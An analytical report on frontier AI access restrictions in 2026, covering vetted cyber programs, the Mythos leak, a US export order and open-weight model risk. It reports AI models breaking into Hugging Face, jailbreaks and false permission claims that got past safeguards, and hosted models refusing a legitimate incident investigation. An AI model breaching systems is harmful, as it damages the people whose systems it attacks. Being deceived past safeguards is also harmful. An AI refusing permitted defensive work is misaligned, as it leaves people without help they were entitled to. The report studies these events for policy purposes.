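Z.AI planned to wait about two weeks between announcing GLM-5.3 and publishing its weights. Such a delay can give defenders time to prepare, but it can also let the developer sell access before other hosts can offer the model. Moonshot left a similar gap of 12 days with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The timing alone does not show that Z.AI was being careful.

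A short delay also does much less than a pause in training, which gives OpenAI time to fix its systems before deciding whether to release the model. The delay would be stronger evidence of restraint if the company had used it to test the weights and had been prepared to cancel the release.

### What employees asked for

On 28 July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", four days after a group of companies published one defending open weights. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers included Amodei and Pachocki. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) summarizes their concern as intense competitive pressure while AI is speeding up AI research.

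The letter shows that many people inside these companies want to go slower and doubt their employers can do it alone. Their view deserves weight because they see how their companies make decisions. But their request for government action doesn't bind those companies, and it is also convenient for a company in the lead, since it shifts responsibility to government and any resulting rules would slow its rivals too.

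OpenAI reported its first pause three weeks later. The Hugging Face incident is a likelier cause than the letter, because OpenAI had begun restricting its research systems after the incident and before the letter appeared. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei argued that the industry should slow down but still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to KTVU.

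### What companies do without changing the text

A company can become more or less careful without editing its rules. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's 2025 framework appeared shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. If those reports are right, OpenAI made a change that does not show up in a comparison of the framework's two versions. That change would be better evidence of commercial pressure than the exception for rivals, because it is something OpenAI did rather than something it might do.

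Anthropic's policy became less strict in 2026, but most of what its customers experienced became stricter. If Amodei's account is right, the company was holding back Mythos in the same months that it dropped its promise to pause. It then released Fable 5 with much stronger safeguards than its earlier models had.

The companies also interpret their own rules. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk report is adequate. The board and a separate trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but it checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the safeguards were good enough.

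Rules that change often are also harder to hold a company to. The first version of Anthropic's policy lasted 13 months. Between 24 February and 8 July 2026, the company issued five versions, according to the dates in version 3.4. Some of those revisions may have been minor, but an outsider checking whether Anthropic kept its commitments has to find out which version applied at the time.

Comparing documents also works only for developers that publish detailed promises. Anthropic drew criticism in February because it had made an unusually clear commitment and then withdrew it. A count of broken or weakened promises would make a developer that never promised to pause look more reliable than Anthropic, even if that developer had never slowed down.

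## Restricted release and vetted access in practice

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so Anthropic restricted hacking ability in 2026 mainly by deciding who could use which version. About 50 organizations had access to a Mythos model in April, and by October individual security researchers with a paid subscription could apply for access.

*Structured Access* (2022), by AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane, describes structured access as a middle course between publishing a model and keeping it private. Developers use it to some extent whenever they host a model, and vetted access goes further by setting different limits for different users.

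| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organizations get Mythos Preview | |
| About 23 April | | GPT-5.5 goes on general release |
| 7 May | | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure get GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| 2 June | About 150 more organizations can join | |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, and selected partners get Mythos 5 | |
| 12 June | Both new models go offline for everyone | |
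| 26 June | Some US organizations may use Mythos 5 again | About 20 approved companies get GPT-5.6 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public | |
| 9 July | | GPT-5.6 goes on general release |
| 21 August | Mythos 5 becomes available inside Claude Security, a tool that scans code for flaws | |
| 6 October | Verified security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access | |

### From 50 organizations to a public release

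Anthropic announced Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, a program that let selected organizations use the model to secure important software. The company considered the model too good at finding and exploiting flaws to sell to everyone. The first partners included Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

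The 150 organizations Anthropic invited in June came from more than 15 countries, and many ran power, water, healthcare or communications services. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

In the same announcement, Anthropic said that a general release would require safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. It released Fable 5 to the public a week later. The likely explanation is that Anthropic wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but the ones it had were only strong. Fable 5 blocked most security work, including harmless work, so the public could use the model for other tasks but had access to little of its hacking ability.

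### The leak on launch day

A handful of outsiders were using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. They belonged to a private Discord group, and one worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The group still had access when Bloomberg published its report about two weeks later, but had reportedly not used the model for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a vendor's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected (Tech Brew, 2026).

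*Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin that month from California's cybersecurity center (Cal-CSIC), describes Glasswing as managing the risk of misuse by restricting the model to secure partner and vendor environments. The outsiders reportedly gained access to the model through one of those environments.

David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also inferred that China must already have breached the model. The first claim is much better supported than the second. A contractor's access explains how a chat group got in but doesn't show that anyone else did. A foreign intelligence service could, however, recruit a contractor too.

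Nobody has reported that the group obtained the weights, so Anthropic could still shut the group out. But a developer has to notice an intruder before it can close the account, and Anthropic's monitoring apparently hadn't stopped this group after two weeks.

### The June order

On the evening of Friday 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5, the Commerce Department barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

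The government feared that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026) in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. A complete bypass would have given the public the ability that Anthropic had said in April was too risky to distribute. Johnson reports in *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* that the bypass found by Amazon's researchers convinced officials that such jailbreaks were imminent.

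Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. It argued that this did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted them to do so through a legal process with clear rules and technical evidence.

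On the published evidence, Amazon's finding was a weak reason to withdraw a model, since less capable models that stayed on sale could do the same things. The government's wider worry was more reasonable, but the order was a poor response because nationality is a poor predictor of who would misuse a jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to tell its users apart by nationality, the order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while barring a foreign engineer who worked on its safeguards.

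Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June, allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The government lifted the remaining controls four days later, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier and CAISI had tested it. The public had been without Fable 5 for 19 days. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

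OpenAI faced similar pressure. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had expected a staggered release, but not that the government would approve each of the first 20 or so customers. OpenAI agreed to the request but said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI put it on general release after 13 days.

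For a few days in late June, the government was holding back the newest models of both leading developers. Neither could take customers from the other by releasing its best model freely, which eased the competitive pressure between them but did not slow the Chinese developers.

### How many months the restriction bought

Anthropic's lead lasted anywhere from two weeks to five months, depending on what counts as matching Mythos Preview.

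| Event | Date in 2026 | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, which nearly matches Mythos Preview in a simulated network attack | About 23 April | 16 days |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 with strong safeguards | 9 June | 63 days |
| OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 Sol, which nearly matches Mythos Preview at writing exploits | 26 June | 80 days |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to the public | 9 July | 93 days |
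| Z.AI releases GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that nearly matches Mythos Preview's exploit results in Anthropic's tests | August | Four to five months |

The 16-day figure is too low. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). A difference of one attempt means little. But many of the early tests comparing the two models were too easy for both to show a large gap. On newer, harder tests, Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

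GPT-5.6 Sol came closer. On ExploitBench, OpenAI reported scores of 73.5 per cent for Sol, 74.2 for Mythos Preview and 78 for Mythos 5, according to the security vendor Penligent. The 0.7-point gap between Sol and Mythos Preview is far smaller than the effect of running the test differently, since CAISI measured only 57.2 for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, judged from Sol's system card that it still fell short of Mythos, and OpenAI said Sol could not complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. A fair estimate of Anthropic's lead over its closest rival is therefore about three months, though this may be slightly too short.

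For containment, GLM-5.3 is the more important comparison because its weights are public. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April with weak safeguards, attackers could have used it four to five months before they could download a model that wrote exploits almost as well. If Anthropic had had safeguards as strong as Fable 5's in April, the restriction would have gained only the 63 days until Fable 5 came out. Rivals would have needed time to catch up in either case, although a public release in April might have helped them by giving them the model's answers to copy.

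Anthropic had expected a longer lead. On 2 June it predicted that many other companies would have models in the class of Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol 24 days later, and GLM-5.3 arrived within three months. The prediction may still prove right, since it was about many companies and these are only two, but defenders who relied on having at least six months would have had less time than they planned for.

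In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argues that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is an unwinnable battle. He expects that everyone will be able to run a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. When he wrote this in late June, the open models he discussed were still worse than the leading closed ones at finding and exploiting flaws. GLM-5.3 soon proved him largely right about exploits, but it was still far worse than the best closed models at long attacks. By then, Anthropic was restricting Mythos 5, which was better than the model GLM-5.3 had nearly matched.

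### Did competition widen access?

OpenAI was more open than Anthropic from the start. It sold GPT-5.5 to the public and let defenders apply for versions with fewer limits while Anthropic was still choosing its partners individually. Anthropic then widened access in June, August and October, as premise 3 predicts, but it could have done so without a rival. It had said in April that it wanted to release models of this class to the public eventually, and each expansion gave more defenders a chance to prepare.

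Both companies also made the default versions of their models stricter. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those of its earlier models. They therefore tightened limits for unvetted customers while loosening them for vetted ones, whereas a simple race to the bottom would have loosened limits for both groups.

### Why developers check the user

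Uren describes a report by OALABS Research on a man in Addis Ababa who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies. The man told the models he had permission. Across more than 1,000 sessions, Opus 4.5 flagged nine violations of its usage rules and GPT-5.2 flagged one.

Uren concludes from this that only the user's intent separates legitimate security work from crime, and that strict safeguards on every model will do little to help governments. But the case also supports vetting. A developer that can't judge a request by its wording can ask for evidence about the person who sent it, such as proof of employment or a record of earlier work. The man in Addis Ababa would have had to fake this evidence, which is much harder than falsely claiming to have a client.

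### What an applicant has to do

Anthropic replaced Glasswing and an older program for security professionals with an expanded Cyber Verification Program on 6 October. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that its models on general release block most hacking-related work by default. An applicant who needs more goes through these steps, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

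1. The applicant proves who they are. An individual shows an original government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number.
2. The applicant describes the security work and how Claude would help. Anyone who wants to carry out simulated attacks needs further evidence, such as certifications, an accreditation or a redacted report from an earlier test.
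3. The organization confirms that its accounts are secure. At the lowest level, it needs multi-factor authentication and must replace the keys its software uses to reach Claude at least every seven days. Higher levels also require background checks and company-controlled devices.
4. The applicant normally agrees to let Anthropic keep records of what they do with the model. Some organizations have an exemption.
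5. Anthropic approves one of three levels of access and relaxes its classifiers to match. In most business products, an administrator then chooses which staff can use it.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Investigating attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Authorized simulated attacks and exploit development | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
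| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

All three levels include Mythos models, so the main difference is what the classifiers let through. Anthropic measured this by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten multi-stage hacking challenges five times each, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Without verified access, the classifiers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none and the model completed 34.

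OpenAI's system is similar. In May it offered a default version of GPT-5.5, a version with fewer refusals for members of its Trusted Access for Cyber program, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialized work. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable. So the vetting determined how much of an existing ability a customer could use.

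OpenAI's later access levels are called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. On OpenAI's own set of advanced hacking requests, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5 per cent by default and 2.0 per cent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the version that comes with Red access, answered 95 per cent. OpenAI counted answers and Anthropic counted completed attacks, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, at both companies the lower level unlocks very little of the most dangerous work.

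Basic membership in the program is still useful to a criminal. In OpenAI's demonstration, the default model refused to write an exploit for a publicly known flaw, while the version for basic members wrote a working one. That version refused to use the exploit on a live target, but someone with other tools could do that without the model.

### Wrongly admitted users and stolen accounts

The formula for the unilateralist's curse illustrates Lindner's point about the growing number of people with access. If each partner independently has a 1 per cent chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is about 39 per cent with 50 partners and 87 per cent with 200. The 1 per cent figure is illustrative, and partners that use the same contractor don't fail independently. But Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers will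 need advanced hacking tools. At that scale some unsuitable people are bound to get in, so a vetted program depends on finding them quickly.

Anthropic retains customers' data for 30 days, partly to spot jailbreaks that a user spreads over many requests, as VKTR explains. Customers with an exemption can use the program without leaving these records. Anthropic presumably trusts these customers, but a thief who took over one of their accounts would also be exempt. Anthropic is developing a way for eligible companies to store the data in cloud systems they control while it still checks for misuse.

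Account security rules make theft harder and limit how long stolen access lasts. In the case described earlier, criminals used a company's stolen key for about three weeks. Replacing the key every seven days would have stopped them sooner, unless they could also steal the new one. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived keys at any level.

Anthropic can enforce some of these rules itself, for example by keeping a workspace on its developer platform inactive until the settings for keys are correct. For other requirements, including background checks, it relies on the organization's assurance. These checks might not have stopped the Discord group, since one of its members reportedly had a genuine job with a contractor.

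Approved customers could also pass their access on to others, as resellers in China already do with ordinary Claude accounts, though Anthropic forbids it. A security firm needs separate approval to use its access for client work, and clients may see only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let a firm's customers prompt the model themselves.

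### Defenders left outside

Tech Brew pointed out that in April the Discord group had access to Mythos Preview before the US cybersecurity agency CISA did. Anthropic chose partners whose failure could harm the most people, which makes sense when places are limited. But this favors large organizations, and Lindner thinks smaller ones will have the most trouble keeping up with AI-assisted attacks.

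Even after the June expansion, Project Glasswing had room for about 200 organizations. If "hundreds of thousands" needed such tools, and the true number was at the low end, about 200,000, the project covered one in a thousand of them.

The October program reaches many more defenders but still excludes some. Independent researchers can't get Red Team Access, however good their record. A small testing firm without a recognized accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old and two testers with certificates. These rules keep out shell companies that a criminal could set up quickly, but also honest firms less than a year old. Customers who use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service can join only if they have an exemption from data retention, because Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review that the program otherwise requires.

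Defenders don't always need direct access to a model. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 would soon be available in partners' defensive tools as well as in Claude Security. A hospital could then have its software checked without employing a specialist who could pass vetting. This is a stricter form of structured access, since the hospital gets the results but can't direct the model.

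### Who decides

Anthropic decides who qualifies for Defense Access and Red Team Access. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its rules. Anthropic also sells the product, so it has a commercial reason to approve large customers quickly. Its decisions affect competition in other industries, because a security company that gets Mythos can offer services that a rejected competitor can't. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has abused this position, but outsiders have few ways to check.

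Some people also suspect that restricting a model is good advertising. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing" in April, and Lindner wasn't sure how much of the danger was hype. Altman was talking about a competitor, and by late June his own company was releasing GPT-5.6 to a few approved customers. AISI's tests also show that the danger was real. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

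Governments could take over these decisions, but the events of June suggest that this may not be simple. The Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to withdraw two models overnight. A few weeks later, when GPT-5.6 was about to go on general release in July, a White House official told Axios that the government neither requires nor grants permission for such releases, and that their timing rests "entirely with the companies" (*Scoop*, 2026).

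For Specialized Access, Anthropic now reviews each applicant together with the US government. Officials may know of threats that the company can't see, which is useful when an applicant wants to attack a power grid's control systems, even with permission. Joint review also makes a foreign grid operator's access depend partly on the US government. Glasswing's foreign partners had already faced this dependence in June, when the first approvals to resume using Mythos 5 went only to organizations in the United States.

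## Whether wider access adds harm or strengthens defence

If the people who get past a restriction could have done the same harm without the model, its failure changes little. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a procedure for judging open-weight releases around this idea of marginal risk. It has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
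2. Describe how much of this harm already happens without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defenses.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the harm despite those defenses.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps by using the same models.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The fourth step requires a baseline, and the answer can depend on which one is chosen. A downloadable model that writes exploits adds a great deal to what a criminal can do with a search engine. It adds much less if the criminal can already jailbreak an equally capable hosted model for $24, the cost of FAR.AI's cheapest attack on Grok 4.5. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that closed models are safer without checking how well their safeguards work.

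They applied the procedure to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. This explained some of the disagreement in the field. One researcher could show that a model gave accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and another could reply that the same information was on the internet. In their own preliminary assessments of two threats, they found that open-weight models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but considerable risk in fake sexual images of real people. Anyone could tune an image model to a particular person, and many such models ran on a phone.

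The procedure doesn't weigh harms against benefits, and it can't cover harms that nobody has thought of. The reassuring February 2024 result on software flaws also rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improvements in models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Tse and colleagues complain that most evaluations still don't compare open-weight models systematically with a baseline.

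### Novices in a laboratory

The best experiment in biology has a baseline. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without safety classifiers. The other 76, the baseline group, had the internet with AI tools blocked.

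Both groups spent 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no biology teaching. The five tasks resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff judging the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

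Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed all three. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its finding of no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect.

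The secondary results modestly favour AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In cell culture, 69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In an analysis designed after seeing the data, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

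One common explanation for these results is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that people get only from practice. If that was the main obstacle, better models might not help much. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice. For example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to join them, while a 2026 model got both right. Novices who follow correct advice may do considerably better, though nobody has published a repeat of the trial to check.

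Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also doubt that inexperience offers much protection, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They and Rodriguez's team published through SecureBio, which works to reduce biological threats, so both teams start from concern about this danger. Hong and colleagues agree that their trial can't serve as a worst-case estimate. Users are getting better at working with AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model.

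In other ways the trial was easier than a real attempt. The organizers provided a working laboratory and all the materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra describes getting information from a model as one small step towards an attack. An attacker would also have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it.

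Guerra's team found that open-weight models were close to frontier models in biology and that removing their safeguards was cheap and trivial. Advanced AI capabilities in biology have therefore already spread, but this doesn't show how much harm their spread adds. Guerra says the risk of a whole attack is really hard to test, and no one can stage an attack to measure it. There is some evidence that violent groups want help from AI. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports University of Cambridge research on Boko Haram militants who used several AI tools for tasks that included designing explosive devices. Most of those tools were hosted models, and the weapons were conventional.

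### Firefox, defended and attacked

Computer security has direct evidence from both sides, some of it about the same program. Mozilla used an early version of Mythos Preview to look for flaws in Firefox. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*.

Mythos Preview found 271 of these 423 bugs, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Outsiders reported another 41. Mythos Preview, other models and older methods each found about a third of the remaining 111. Altogether, Mythos Preview found about 308 of the 423, or 73 per cent.

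Early access to Mythos Preview only partly explains Mozilla's results. Mozilla had already built a system in which models run code to check suspected flaws, and it had found many flaws with Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy. More than 100 people also contributed code to the work. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, but it doesn't check whether each one could be used in a real attack, and an attacker usually needs several to take over the browser.

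Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that such work could end the attacker's long-standing advantage. Attackers needed only one flaw, while defenders had to close them all, including those that automated tools missed and only an expensive expert could find. If a model can find every such flaw cheaply, defenders can fix them before attackers find them.

Six months later, an open-weight model could attack the same browser. Like many open-source projects, Mozilla publishes security fixes in its code before it ships them to users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit that interval. It produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, each for about $1,000 in computing. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker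 to read files on their computer. The fastest attempt took 12 of the 48 hours allowed. No provider's safeguards, including Z.AI's, stopped the work.

The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Epoch AI, where the researchers work, spent over $100,000 in total on its Firefox research. It spent around $100,000 more on Google's Chrome browser without success. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

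Their study has no comparison group either, but other work gives a rough baseline. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 publicly known flaws. In the paper's own tests at Anthropic, Mythos Preview turned 8 of 18 Firefox fixes into working exploits, and Opus 4.8 turned two with its safeguards off. These tests used one component of the browser, so they were easier than Epoch AI's. A skilled team or someone with unrestricted access to Mythos Preview could therefore already do this kind of work. GLM-5.3 adds the most for the far larger number of people who have neither the skill nor that access. The low estimate from 2024 no longer seems right for this kind of attack.

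Criminals have begun to automate it too. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* describes the first case Google had identified in which attackers' AI went from a published fix to an attempted break-in without a person directing each step. In a separate campaign in August, attackers used language models against hundreds of organizations that ran the same print-management software. The tool in the first case could use both local models and outside AI providers, so it's unclear how much the attackers depended on open weights.

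In November OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 more flaws in Firefox (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). Epoch AI (2026) counted around 1,550 serious flaws that notable organizations published in June, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Each fix protects the people who install it, but attackers can study it for clues about how to attack people who haven't.

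### How Hugging Face investigated its break-in

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that they first tried leading hosted models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable among the models that refused.

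The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers. It helped them reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days, without sending the stolen passwords and keys in the log outside the company.

This is good evidence that open weights can help a defender, and they played no part in the attack itself. According to OpenAI (2026), the closed models behind the attack included GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had been testing with reduced refusals. GLM-5.2 was months behind those models but good enough for the defender's needs. An older model can also be good enough for an attacker.

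Marginal benefit, like marginal risk, must be measured against a baseline. Without GLM-5.2, Hugging Face could have used a weaker downloadable model, worked more slowly by hand or asked for vetted access. OpenAI added the company to its vetted program only after the attack. Under Anthropic's newer program, the fastest target for a decision is two days, which is too slow during a break-in. A company that already had approval would not have to wait, but it would still have to send the log to an outside server.

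Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident. This advice suits the company's business, which depends on sharing open models, but the company also says that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

### The open-weights letter and Amodei's reply

Eight days after that disclosure, 25 companies and organizations published a letter against restricting open weights. They included Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face itself. More signed later, and Willison put the total at 235 companies by 2 August 2026.

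NVIDIA's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since nobody can recall the weights once they are released and modified copies are hard to trace. But it argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. It predicts that many independent teams will find and fix more flaws than a few companies could.

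The experience of Mozilla and Hugging Face partly supports this. Finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to attack, and defenders have access to their own systems. But Mozilla's largest gains came from a closed model that few others had. The letter also gives no estimate of how quickly defenders act on what they find, and its argument about attack and defence concerns computers, not biology.

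Anthropic didn't sign the letter. In a reply on Anthropic's website, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that stopping American businesses from using them would do nothing about criminals. He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access and increase competition, but disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it at least as likely to help attackers more.

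His example was biology, where he fears that a sufficiently capable model could let someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind points out in The Irish Times that the information behind a biological weapon also helps scientists make an antidote or vaccine. Both claims can be true, because attackers and defenders can need very different amounts of time to act on the same information.

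Amodei wants thorough testing before release to settle such questions. Testing can show how much a model helps an attacker, but not how soon a hospital will update its computers or how fast a factory can make a vaccine, so much of the disagreement would remain.

Critics saw a commercial motive in Anthropic's position on open weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* quotes the investor Bill Gurley, who said that open weights compete "with their corporate economic strategy". David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, accused Anthropic of trying to "kneecap open source". The article adds that Anthropic had argued similarly in June against the order on Fable 5, saying that rivals already sold the capability in question. About 100 security leaders complained at the time that the order had taken the best models away from defenders.

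The Next Web also gives Anthropic's best answer to the charge of inconsistency, which is that selling access to a model the company still controls is different from publishing one that anyone can copy forever. But Anthropic has a financial interest in this argument, because free models undercut its prices. Many of the letter's signatories have opposing interests. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that open-weight models run on. Fortune (2026) questioned whether the signatories' support was genuine.

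These motives are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show who is right about viruses or browsers. The software developer jyn acknowledges Anthropic's financial motive but still agrees with its warning about open models, because cheap models that can hack are now available without safeguards. Jyn thinks that defenders can use frontier models to find and fix flaws quickly, and that the hard part is getting the fixes installed.

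### Patching a browser and making a vaccine

The balance depends on whether defenders can prepare before attackers catch up. In hacking, open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly four to seven months, so a developer that gives a new model to defenders first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, gives them about that long to prepare. Mozilla used the time to ship fixes for those 271 flaws in April, before GLM-5.3 appeared in August.

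A head start like this helps with old flaws. After it ends, every new fix starts a much shorter race. Suppose a fix is public for R days before its release, users take another U days to install it, and an attacker needs X days to turn it into an exploit. The number of days on which the attacker can strike is

E = R + U − X

or zero if the result is negative. Xiao and colleagues found a median R of 19 days for Firefox fixes in early 2026. Epoch AI's time limit suggests an X of about 2 days. If users take 3 days to install an update, E is 19 + 3 − 2 = 20 days.

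| Case, with X = 2 days | R | U | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, with the gap of early 2026 | 19 | 3 | 20 |
| Firefox with weekly releases, longest wait | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| Firefox, if fixes stay private until release | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Office computers on Windows Autopatch | 0 | 11 | 9 |
| A router that its owner updates after two months | 0 | 60 | 58 |

The installation times for Firefox and the router are illustrative. The 11 days for Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service, come from Xiao and colleagues, who say it forces a restart on day 11. Nobody has shown that GLM-5.3 can attack Windows in two days, but Mythos Preview produced its first crash from a Windows fix in 31 minutes.

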